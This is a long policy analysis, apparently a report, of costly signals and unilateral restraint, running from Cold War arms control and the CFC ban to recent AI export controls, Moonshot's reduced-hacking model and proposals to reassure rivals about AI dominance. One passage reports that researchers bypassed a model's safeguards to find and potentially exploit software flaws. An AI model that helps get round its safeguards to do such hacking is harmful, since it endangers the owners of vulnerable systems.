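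The treaty organization confirmed only that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. According to Rusten, it located them more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva experts of 1958 had hoped to detect underground. Both events were far below the 500-tonne threshold, so nobody could determine their cause from the network's data alone. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared later that month, no other government had confirmed the American charge, though the paper noted that the charge fitted earlier speculation by outside experts. China denied the charge and accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

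The experiments that governments use in place of nuclear tests add to these suspicions. The United States, Russia and China all remain active at their old test sites, and outsiders cannot easily tell a legal subcritical experiment from a tiny illegal explosion. Russia and others have questioned even the chemical explosions that the United States set off in a Nevada tunnel in 2023 and 2024 to improve its detection of small tests. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, announced another such experiment. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), it imitated a decoupled test.

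In 2023 Jill Hruby, the agency's head at the time, proposed a form of demonstrative verification in which the United States, Russia and China would let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. A self-sustaining chain reaction releases a burst of neutrons, so visitors could check for one without learning everything about the weapon. They still could not rule out an experiment somewhere else.

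The United States and Russia have the most test data, so restraint is still in their interest. Rusten argues that China would gain more than either of them from a new round of tests, and experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that American tests would give other countries a chance to catch up. But the belief that a rival is already cheating can outweigh that interest. Cadell reports, in *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, that when DiNanno accused China of a secretive nuclear test, he also said that secret Chinese and Russian testing justified American "parallel steps".

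The pause still held in late 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director said in September that no state was openly violating the treaty, and that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year toward explosive testing but was probably still exploring its options. In November, Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

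## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the opening act in each of the six cases. "Rival" means the government or group of governments whose response mattered most. In the 1978 case, the rival was the European Community.

| | Soviet test halt, March 1958 | US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Soviet test halt, 1985 | US nuclear cuts, September 1991 | Soviet test halt, October 1991 |
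|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender gave up | Nuclear tests, for about six months | Its stocks and all offensive work | CFCs in most spray cans | Nuclear tests, for a year and a half | Thousands of short-range weapons | Nuclear tests, in a pause that Russia continued |
| Did it still need this? | Not soon, after a long test series | Hardly, by its own analysis | Less each year, though producers lost sales | Little in 1985, more in 1986 | Little, once the Warsaw Pact was gone | Little, after losing its main test site |
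| Was the rival still building? | Yes, with tests due that summer | Yes, in secret | Yes, mainly for sprays | Yes, new missiles and bombers | Partly | Much less than before |
| Could outsiders check? | Tests in the air, but not small ones underground | Declared sites only | Yes, by analysing a can | Mostly | Hardly, since nobody could count stored warheads | All but very small tests |
| How did the sender announce it? | Publicly | Publicly, apparently without telling Moscow first | Through a published rule | By letter a day ahead | By briefing and telephone the same day | By telephone an hour ahead |
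| How did the rival see it in private? | As propaganda | Unknown, though later testimony points to disbelief | As impulsive, and often as a trade ploy | Mostly as propaganda | Gorbachev welcomed it, his generals less so | Little sign that motives mattered |
| Did the rival reciprocate? | Yes, that November | On paper only | Modestly | No | Yes, in eight days | Yes, after a year |
| Years to a treaty | 5, for a partial ban | 2½ | 9½ | No new one, but two old ones took effect after 5 | None on these weapons | 5, but it is not in force |

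### Why some rivals reciprocated

All six senders could largely do without what they gave up, so differences in how much they sacrificed explain little about how others responded. The clearest sacrifice was the second year of Gorbachev's first moratorium, and the United States kept testing throughout. His halt of October 1991 was a much smaller sacrifice, yet Congress followed within a year. These cases cannot refute the theory of costly signals, because no government gave up a weapon it badly needed and nobody knows how a rival would have reacted if one had.

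Bidgood and Revill conclude that unilateral initiatives may work better once weapons development has levelled off. The cases in the table mostly support this. The United States refused to stop testing while it was building up its arsenal, and agreed when it needed few new warheads. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme as genetic engineering was opening up new possibilities. The 1991 cuts fit less well, because several Soviet missiles were still in development, but Gorbachev left some of these out of his reply.

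A broader version of this explanation fits all six cases: the rival matched the act to the extent that it could do so without giving up much. In 1958 Washington joined the pause after finishing its summer tests. Moscow could sign a treaty on biological weapons and still keep the programme it valued, because there were no inspections. European governments promised a cut in spray use that their companies had nearly completed. A test halt in 1985 would have interrupted American weapons plans, whereas the cuts of 1991 were expected to save Moscow money and bring warheads back from restless republics. By 1992 many American legislators saw little need for more tests. A government that considered only what it would have to give up could have responded in each of these ways without deciding whether the sender was sincere. But historians partly infer what a government thought it would have to give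 up from what it then did, which tilts the evidence in favour of this explanation.

Trust had more to do with how rivals interpreted an act than with whether they matched it. Bidgood and Revill argue that a rival must already have a fair amount of trust to interpret an initiative correctly. They point out that most of Reagan's officials hardly knew Gorbachev in 1985, whereas Bush had been dealing with him since that year, first as vice-president. Gorbachev in 1991 is the only leader in the table who clearly accepted an act as sincere, and he already trusted Bush. But Eisenhower's government joined a pause even though it considered the move that began it propaganda. Trust also varies by subject. Western European countries relied on the United States for their defence but still suspected it of using the ozone issue to help its chemical companies.

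The case for private notice rests mainly on the contrast between 1985 and 1991. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Bush's telephone call, his relationship with Gorbachev or the size of his cuts made the difference, and think all three probably helped. In an annex to their study, Tong Zhao puts more weight on publicity, arguing that both governments undermined promising offers in 1985 by rushing to claim credit. Yet Nixon apparently gave Moscow no notice, and a treaty followed sooner than after any other act in the table. Bidgood and Revill's advice to discuss a plan with the rival well before announcing it is sensible but largely untested. None of the six senders did this, though Kennedy came closest with his secret messages to Khrushchev before his speech of June 1963.

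The Soviet Union persisted with its nuclear test moratorium from 1985 to 1987, but the United States did not reciprocate. Bush did not need to persist in 1991 because the Soviet Union reciprocated quickly. The test pause that began in the 1990s has lasted far longer than the others, but mostly among governments that can manage without tests. It may therefore have lasted because these governments give up little by not testing, rather than because trust has grown.

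Verification does not explain the rivals' first responses either. The spray ban was the easiest measure for outsiders to check, yet it earned Washington little trust, while Moscow matched the 1991 cuts within days even though outsiders could hardly check them. Verification mattered more later. It influenced which tests the 1963 treaty covered, and the lack of it helped the Soviet Union hide its biological programme and left the 1991 promises open to dispute.

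Bidgood and Revill also find that responses are often delayed or indirect, even when an initiative succeeds. The table also shows that a quick response need not lead to a treaty. The fastest reply, in 1991, produced no binding limit on the weapons concerned. The slowest process began with spray cans and ended in a strong treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

### Whether leaders must take political risks

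Andrew Bowen's 2021 dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across*, compares nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States between 1955 and 1988. It draws on archives to establish whether American officials thought each one was genuine:

| Kind of signal | American officials believed it | They did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control offers and talks | The two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in the 1970s | The disarmament proposal of May 1955 |
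| Troop cuts | 1960 and 1988 | 1956 |
| Agreements to ease tension | The Helsinki Accords of 1975 | The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972 |

Bowen explains this pattern by who suffers the consequences. A dictator can pass an economic loss on to the population, but he puts his own position at risk if he angers the army, the security services or powerful colleagues.

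In the Helsinki Accords, for example, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to provisions on human rights and the free movement of people and information to get the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. He did so even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, feared that the provisions would cause unrest at home. Henry Kissinger, who had shown little interest in the talks, came to believe that Moscow was sincere. Just before the summit, he reminded President Ford that Brezhnev still had to "face his colleagues".

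Bowen limits the theory to democratic officials judging an autocratic government in peacetime, so of the six cases in the table, it applies only to the Soviet test halts. American officials saw almost no sacrifice in the 1958 halt and dismissed it, as the theory predicts. The 1985 moratorium is harder to explain, because they called it propaganda even though they saw signs that Gorbachev was taking a political risk.

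Perhaps Gorbachev looked too secure. Bidgood and Revill write that he had replaced experienced officials and strengthened his hold on arms control policy. But according to Bowen, a leader can also take too much risk. In 1988 American officials believed that Gorbachev's troop cuts were sincere but feared that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse them. In the 1950s Dulles often dismissed Soviet offers because he thought weakness had forced Moscow to make them. If a signal can fail because a leader is too safe, too exposed or forced to act by weakness, the theory can explain almost any failure unless researchers measure the risk before looking at the outcome.

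The same evidence of political risk can also support opposite conclusions. In 1956 Khrushchev asked Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, whether the United States would reduce its forces if the Soviet Union cut a million men. When Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would agree, Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals". Bowen takes the remark as evidence that Khrushchev was willing to defy the generals. An American listener could equally have concluded that they were no threat to him. American officials did not believe that year's cut.

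Bowen also finds that American officials believed Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut was genuine but remained wary of Soviet intentions, so even a signal that a rival believes may not change its policy. Many also thought a smaller Soviet army would fight better in a nuclear war, much as American officials later thought Gorbachev had stopped testing because he had finished his tests. Bowen rates arms control talks as the most effective kind of signal and agreements to ease tension as the least effective, but with three cases of each kind, the success rates differ by at most one case.

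### Experiments on how people judge costly signals

Experimenters can show the same act to people who begin with different opinions. This comes closer than the historical record can to testing how a friendlier Washington would have received the 1985 announcement. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) did this in *The Price of Peace*, in two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

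Costly signals drove opinions further apart because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, people's tendency to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that does not.

Hostile observers can also change their minds less than others without being biased. Suppose sincere governments make a certain gesture 90% of the time and insincere ones 60%. After seeing the gesture, an observer who starts out 10% confident that a government is sincere should rise to about 14%, while one who starts at 50% should rise to 60%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to about 46, although both have reasoned correctly.

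Two people who put the chance that a government is sincere at 20% and 80% should end up slightly closer together after seeing the same gesture. If their opinions move apart, either at least one of them is reasoning badly or they disagree about how often an insincere government would make that gesture. Matlock's view of the 1985 moratorium could have rested on such a disagreement. Either way, the people the government most needs to persuade are the hardest to move.

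Another survey experiment suggests that people are also less likely to recognize conciliatory acts than hostile ones. *Quick on the Draw* tested how a representative sample of Americans judged another country's troop movements. Respondents saw mobilizing a small part of an army as hostile, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If officials think the same way, a government that makes a large cut could lose the benefit by making a small deployment elsewhere.

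Officials may judge signals differently from the public. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested this in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* with an experiment on both members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and ordinary citizens. Sunk costs and tied hands influenced the judgments of both groups. But the experiment was about resolve, a country's willingness to stand firm, so it doesn't show that costly signals can convince politicians of an adversary's peaceful aims.

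### The limits of six famous cases

With only six cases, an explanation can fit by chance. A factor that is unrelated to reciprocation and has a 50% chance of being present in each case will match the outcome in all six about once in 64 tries. A researcher who tests ten such factors, each unrelated to the others, has about a 15% chance of finding at least one that matches every case. The real chance is higher, because answers such as "partly" and "modestly" leave room for judgment. This is another reason for caution about the idea that rivals match restraint when doing so requires them to give up little.

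The cases are also unusually famous. Governments signed a new treaty on the same subject within ten years of four of the six acts, but historians have more reason to study initiatives that were followed by treaties. Suppose governments had made 100 unilateral initiatives, and treaties followed 20. If historians wrote about half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, they would cover 14 initiatives, of which 10 preceded treaties. Their readers would think the success rate was 71% when it was 20%.

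A longer list of cases helps only partly, because it still depends on what its compiler counts as a signal. Bowen's appendix lists 29 Soviet signals from the Cold War, including troop cuts in 1955, 1956, 1958 and 1960 that are much less famous than Gorbachev's initiatives, but it leaves out the Soviet test halt of March 1958.

The likely causes also tended to change together. By 1991 relations were warm, much of the arms build-up was over, the Soviet Union needed money, and Bush telephoned in advance. In 1985 nearly all of these conditions were absent, so comparing the two years cannot show which of them mattered. Cases in which only some of the conditions were present are more useful. The 1958 pause shows that a distrustful rival may still reciprocate, and the spray ban shows that allies can doubt the motives behind a measure that anyone can check.

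Finally, few of these governments acted mainly to persuade a rival. Bidgood and Revill find that states often act alone because a problem is urgent or because joint action is not yet possible. Bush wanted to secure Soviet warheads before the country broke up, and the American agencies that banned CFC sprays wanted to protect the ozone layer. A government that designed its restraint as a signal from the start might do better than these, but the six cases offer little evidence either way.

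### Three later pledges

Three recent pledges are a rough test of the pattern, because it was not drawn from them. If the pattern holds, rivals should match the pledges that require them to give up little and refuse to match the others, whatever they think of the sender.

#### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight at a satellite. Such tests can scatter debris that endangers other spacecraft. The United Nations General Assembly took up the commitment that December in resolution 77/41. Sarah Erickson reports in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that 54 companies in 17 countries have also endorsed it, and that Italy proposed in 2025 that governments consider making it legally binding.

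The other major space powers had not matched the American pledge when Erickson wrote, and Zhao describes the Russian and Chinese responses as negative. Verification was probably not the main obstacle, since other countries can track the debris from a shattered satellite. The United States gave up fairly little, because the pledge covers only tests that destroy something, so the country can keep its missiles and test them in other ways. Russia and China could be giving up more by matching it if they want such weapons to threaten the satellites on which American forces depend. That would fit the pattern, but their internal assessments are secret.

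Zhao also argues that Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it than if a third country does, and he suggests letting governments outside the rivalry take the lead. Russia has a competing initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, which it has brought to the United Nations every year since 2014. The dispute resembles the one over CFCs in the early 1980s, when the Americans and the Europeans each wanted the world to adopt a policy they already had.

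#### The Russian pledge on intermediate-range missiles

In February 2019, a day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia said it would not deploy treaty-banned missiles in any region unless American ones appeared there first. The pledge was conditional, so it was only partly unilateral. Dmitry Stefanovich recounts in the same annex that President Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries about the pledge that September. In October 2020, Putin added an offer of mutual inspections.

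The United States showed no interest in discussing the pledge until early 2022, and Russia ended it in August 2025. The pledge lasted six and a half years, more than four times as long as Gorbachev's first moratorium, but neither its duration nor an offer of inspections brought a matching promise.

The United States had two strong reasons to refuse. It accused Russia of having already violated the treaty with the 9M729 missile, so it put little trust in a Russian promise of restraint. It was also developing its own missiles in this class, so it would have given up a lot by matching the pledge. Stefanovich, who defends the Russian record, believes the pledge somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. But he acknowledges the argument that Russia deployed few such missiles because it could not build more, in which case it gave up very little.

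#### The expired limits on strategic weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally.

This restraint fits the pattern for rivals that distrust each other, because for the moment each only had to continue as before. It is weak evidence, though, because only weeks had passed since the treaty expired, too little time to distinguish a decision to hold back from the ordinary delays of enlarging an arsenal.

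## What kind of AI rule could serve as such a signal

In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner proposed that states use AI policy to send costly signals. They feared that governments and companies competing to deploy AI would misjudge each other and escalate by accident, and they looked for AI examples of each of the four kinds of cost.

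A government could tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, or incur costs it can't recover by building test facilities and requiring developers to obtain licences. It could take on ongoing costs by submitting to verification or accounting for how data centres use AI chips. It could also invest in interpretable models, an early expense that it might partly recover later.

Most of these steps would be better evidence that a government believes in the hazard than that its intentions are benign. A government that builds a large testing centre probably thinks AI models need testing, but its army could use the same centre to pick the most capable system. Accounting for chips could reveal more about intent if the government shared the accounts with its rival, because a large secret project would need chips missing from those accounts.

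CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions whose senders lose something if they back down. That definition covers tied hands but not a sunk cost such as a testing centre. The brief warns that companies lead much of AI development and may differ from governments in how costly they consider a signal. It recommends that policymakers test signals in exercises with allies and competitors. They might then learn in advance whether a rival would notice the sacrifice.

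The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put more weight on evidence than on sacrifice. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 American election, he asked what would convince outsiders that an AI developer was not a significant danger to them. They would need high confidence that it would not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let anyone steal its technology. They would also need to know that its statements about risks and uses were complete and accurate, that it had no plan to harm others, and that they would see signs in good time if it formed one.

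The last condition, which concerns benign intent, is the hardest to meet because the same AI system can have harmless and harmful uses. Brundage proposed tracking computing power so that nobody could run a large secret project, and paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who exposed false claims. He also wanted high-profile trials, inspired by the American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. He acknowledged that a decisive signal might require a government to give up more flexibility than it was willing to.

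Brundage deliberately left economic harm out of his definition, which keeps the idea manageable but means a country could ruin its rival's AI industry and still count as benign. European officials in the ozone dispute mainly distrusted American commercial motives, and a rival with similar doubts about AI could accept all of Brundage's evidence and still be suspicious.

### Four tests drawn from the cases

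To judge whether an AI rule should persuade a careful rival, a foreign analyst could ask whether it binds the state's own strongest developers, gives up something the state still wants, is likely to outlast the present government, and lets outsiders check compliance. The rival may still not respond to a rule that meets all four tests, since neither the size of the sacrifice nor the ease of checking explained who reciprocated in the six historical cases.

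A rule that binds the strongest developers is the best evidence of benign intent, provided that it also covers the state's own military projects. The American spray ban of 1978 met a similar standard in commerce, because it restricted American chemical companies but not their foreign competitors. A rule that applies only to small companies, ordinary users or foreigners is weaker evidence, because it leaves the state in control of the most powerful systems.

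If a state gives up something it still wants, that is mainly evidence that it believes in the hazard. Eisenhower discounted the Soviet nuclear test halt of 1958, and an analyst would likewise discount an AI pause that began just after a company had finished training a new model and needed months to prepare the next one.

The United States has already had one AI policy that did not last. Daniels discussed President Biden's new executive order on AI in a December 2023 article that stressed the importance of clear signals, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. A rival that had taken the order as a lasting commitment would have been wrong within fifteen months. A law is harder to undo, but it can contain an escape clause,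 as the 1992 American law against nuclear tests did.

To check compliance with a rule, outsiders must at least know what the rule is. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, it may restrain American companies considerably, but foreign governments cannot tell how much.

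### Why a ban on minor uses would resemble the aerosol ban

Suppose a government banned companies from putting AI chatbots in children's toys or using AI to choose between job applicants, while its leading developers kept training stronger models. The rule might protect people well, but as a signal it would have the same weakness as the spray ban. It would restrict products that companies could easily replace and leave the harder uses alone. Toy makers can leave out the chatbot, and employers can read applications themselves.

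A government's failure to adopt a ban that requires little sacrifice can still change what a rival believes. The table compares such a ban with one that requires a large sacrifice, such as a long halt to training stronger models. The rival is initially 40% confident that the government believes in the hazard, and the adoption rates are invented.

| | Ban on minor uses | Long halt to training |
|---|---|---|
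| Governments that believe in the hazard and adopt it | 90% | 30% |
| Governments that doubt the hazard and adopt it | 60% | 2% |
| Rival's confidence after the government adopts it | 50% | 91% |
| Rival's confidence if the government does not | 14% | 32% |

A halt to training is persuasive evidence that a government believes in the hazard, because almost no government that doubted the hazard would adopt one. Most governments that believe in the hazard would not adopt one either, so a government that declines loses only a little credibility. A government that refuses to ban even the minor uses loses much more, since one that took the danger seriously would probably have done at least that.

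A ban on minor uses could also lead to the same problems that the spray ban later did. The public might think the government had dealt with the problem, and the government would give up an easy concession that it could have traded for one from another country.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that this was the first export control to target specific AI models.

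ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and potentially exploit them. The department lifted its restrictions at the end of the month. On 1 July Fable 5 returned to the public, while Mythos 5 returned only to American organizations that the government had approved.

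The order hurt one of the country's strongest developers, which is some evidence that officials took the danger of AI hacking seriously. It is much weaker evidence of benign intent. The order restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not practically sort its users by nationality. It limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from developing better ones. It lasted just 19 days for Fable 5, and when Mythos 5 came back, the government decided who could use it.

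Outsiders could see that the models had gone offline but not what rule the government was applying. The government had sent its instructions in a private letter, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy that month as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Even Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security, Fortune reported on 13 June 2026. The report also noted that senior Trump advisers had publicly attacked the company. Ball also saw a contradiction in an administration that was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China but wanted to keep the British from using American models.

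Chinese commentators saw the order as an attempt to keep control of the technology. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, compared it to Cold War tactics and described Washington's "tightening grip" on advanced AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the end of the restrictions in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) without commenting on American motives. No public record shows what Chinese officials thought in private.

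China proposed similar controls in mid-October. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Both governments seem to believe that AI hacking is dangerous, but nothing ties the Chinese draft to the American order. Each measure keeps a dangerous capability from foreigners without requiring the state to give it up, so even complete agreement about the danger might not make the two governments trust each other more.

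A rule that mainly restrains the rival requires even less sacrifice from the sender. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop the chips from reaching China. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reports that the next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called this economic coercion. His public statement reveals little about private Chinese opinion, but the only sacrifice a Chinese analyst could see in the rule is American chip makers' lost sales.

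### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. A company made this decision, so it is at most indirect evidence about the Chinese government.

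Moonshot gave up fairly little by cutting its model's hacking skills. On its own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Moonshot reported that an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so customers who wanted a better hacking tool could already get one, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

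Moonshot could measure the effect of its cuts only because it had also trained the more capable version, so the restraint was limited to what it released. Outsiders do not know what happened to the other model, and nothing obliges Moonshot to make similar cuts next time.

The released model is fairly easy for outsiders to check. British and American government institutes had already tested its predecessor, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best models at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the new figures until the company published the model's files, which it had promised to do by 4 November. With the files, testers can measure what the released model can do, but they still cannot confirm the unreleased version's score, which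 they would need to know how much Moonshot had sacrificed.

Moonshot had other reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned American chips, and the Chinese government had proposed its export controls on hacking technology a week before the announcement. An American analyst could not easily tell whether these pressures or a real fear of misuse had motivated the cuts. There is no record of how American officials judged them.

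### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

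A rival can learn from a bill what its sponsors believe, but Sanders and Casar do not speak for the government. President Trump's order on AI oversight, issued the same year, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights emphasizes. A foreign analyst would therefore learn more from how many members of Congress supported the bill than from its text.

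If Congress passed the act, it would be far stronger evidence than either the June order or Moonshot's cuts, because it would stop the country's leading developers from building what they most want to build. A government seeking dominance through AI would have to give up a great deal to do the same, unless the law exempted its own secret projects. The act would probably last longer than an executive order, because a new president could not repeal it alone. But outsiders could tell more easily whether American companies had stopped releasing stronger models than whether anyone was still training them. There is no record of how Chinese officials view the bill.

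### How a rule could spread without persuading anyone

The ozone case suggests a second way a domestic rule can lead to an international one, even if rival governments doubt that the first government is sincere. A company that must obey a strict rule at home loses business to foreign competitors that are not bound by it, and may then want its government to bring them under the same rule. This is partly why DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol.

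But the company might prefer to repeal the rule. Suppose obeying a rule costs an AI developer $100 million a year, plus $300 million in profits lost to foreign competitors. Extending the rule to those competitors would recover the $300 million, while repealing it would recover all $400 million. If a lobbying campaign had a 40% chance of extending the rule and only a 10% chance of repealing it, the company would expect to gain $120 million from seeking extension and $40 million from seeking repeal. If the chance of repeal rose to 50%, the company would do better to seek repeal, with an expected gain of $200 million. A rule therefore has to look durable both for companies to try to spread it and for a rival to trust it.

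American AI rules do not look durable yet. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. This position resembles the American chemical industry's resistance to new rules in 1980 more than its support for a treaty in 1986.

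American companies do face commercial pressure, though. After the June order, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Chinese companies had made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for accessing AI models. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for an amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5. If American companies also had to follow strict rules, they would have a strong reason to want their Chinese competitors regulated.

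Washington could respond to that pressure without seeking common rules. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Fortune (2026) suggested that Chinese progress might lead the government to loosen its controls on American companies, or might encourage officials who wanted to hold back China's industry. American politicians were also looking for ways to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones (distillation). Stopping this would handicap Chinese developers without putting them under the safety rules American companies have to follow.

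The threat of trade sanctions that helped bring European governments to an agreement in 1987 would probably have less force with AI. A ban on Chinese models in the United States would not stop developers elsewhere from using them, and it could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, much of the competition is in other countries, where an American ban would not apply.

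Companies that ask for common rules will also face suspicion about their motives, as DuPont did in Europe. David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favour it. European producers at least stood to profit from CFC substitutes, whereas Chinese AI developers have no comparable reason to want stricter rules, and some profit when American models become unavailable. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, responded to the June order by advertising "a different path". Its shares rose more than 30% on the next trading day, when it also released a new model.

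## Why the precedents may not carry over to AI

None of the governments in the six historical cases was giving up a chance to dominate its rivals permanently. Some researchers think advanced AI could offer that chance, which would make a sincere promise of restraint both more important and harder to believe. AI also differs from the older technologies in how fast it is improving, how easily a state can hide it and who builds it.

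### When the prize outweighs the signal

Patell and Guest ask what would happen if the United States seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on every important question indefinitely. They think such an advantage may turn out to be impossible. But a rival might attack first if it feared that the United States was about to gain one, so the United States would need to reassure the rival beforehand.

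One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today has to remain convincing in a future where the sender is far stronger. A penalty of many billions of dollars might be trivial to a country if AI had multiplied its economy, and a bad reputation matters less when nobody can retaliate. A government's past good behaviour is also weak evidence, because other countries could still punish it at the time.

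Making a large sacrifice up front does not solve this problem. Suppose a preventive war would do 50 units of harm to the United States, and dominance would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 50 units to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would sacrifice up to 150 because it would also gain dominance. Any sacrifice large enough to deter an aggressive government from posing as a restrained one is therefore too large for a restrained government to make.

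The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may want more as more becomes possible. In Patell and Guest's model, if being dominated would be five times as bad for the rival as fighting a war now, the rival will attack whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that a restrained government will later turn aggressive. It might attack even if it trusted the current president completely. American officials had a milder form of this worry in 1988, that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require presidents to consult it before attacking another state, which would make American policy depend less on one person.

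Their main reply to both problems is that real rivals are uncertain. A rival has to estimate whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would then abuse it. Suppose the rival would attack if the overall danger reached 20%, and it puts these chances at 50%, 80% and 60%. The danger is then 24%, so it would attack. A signal that lowered only the last estimate, from 60% to 45%, would reduce the danger to 18%. That would prevent the attack, even though the United States would be far from proving its good intentions. If the rival expected to catch up, the reassurance might also only need to be temporary.

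A government can also signal by making a sacrifice that grows with what it stands to gain from AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word, although an aggressive government might try to take them back by force. Halting the training of stronger models has a similar advantage, because a government gives up more if those models would have been more valuable. Patell and Guest set this option aside because they ask how a state that already has powerful AI could reassure others. They also study only signals of benign intent, so their pessimism about costly signals does not directly apply to a government that wants to show it believes AI is dangerous.

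### A technology that has not levelled off

Bidgood and Revill concluded that rivals may respond better to restraint once weapons development has levelled off. AI is a long way from that point. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. If one country paused for as long as Gorbachev did from 1985 to 1987 and its rival kept up this pace, the rival would end up using about eight times as much computation as when the pause began. To match the pause, the rival would have to give up that growth, and in the historical cases rivals seldom matched restraint that required them to give up so much.

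*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side vulnerable to the other. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept limits. But neither country can be sure that a small lead will last. As long as they are unsure, Daley argues, both might value advance warning of each other's largest training runs, and could agree to declare such runs without limiting them.

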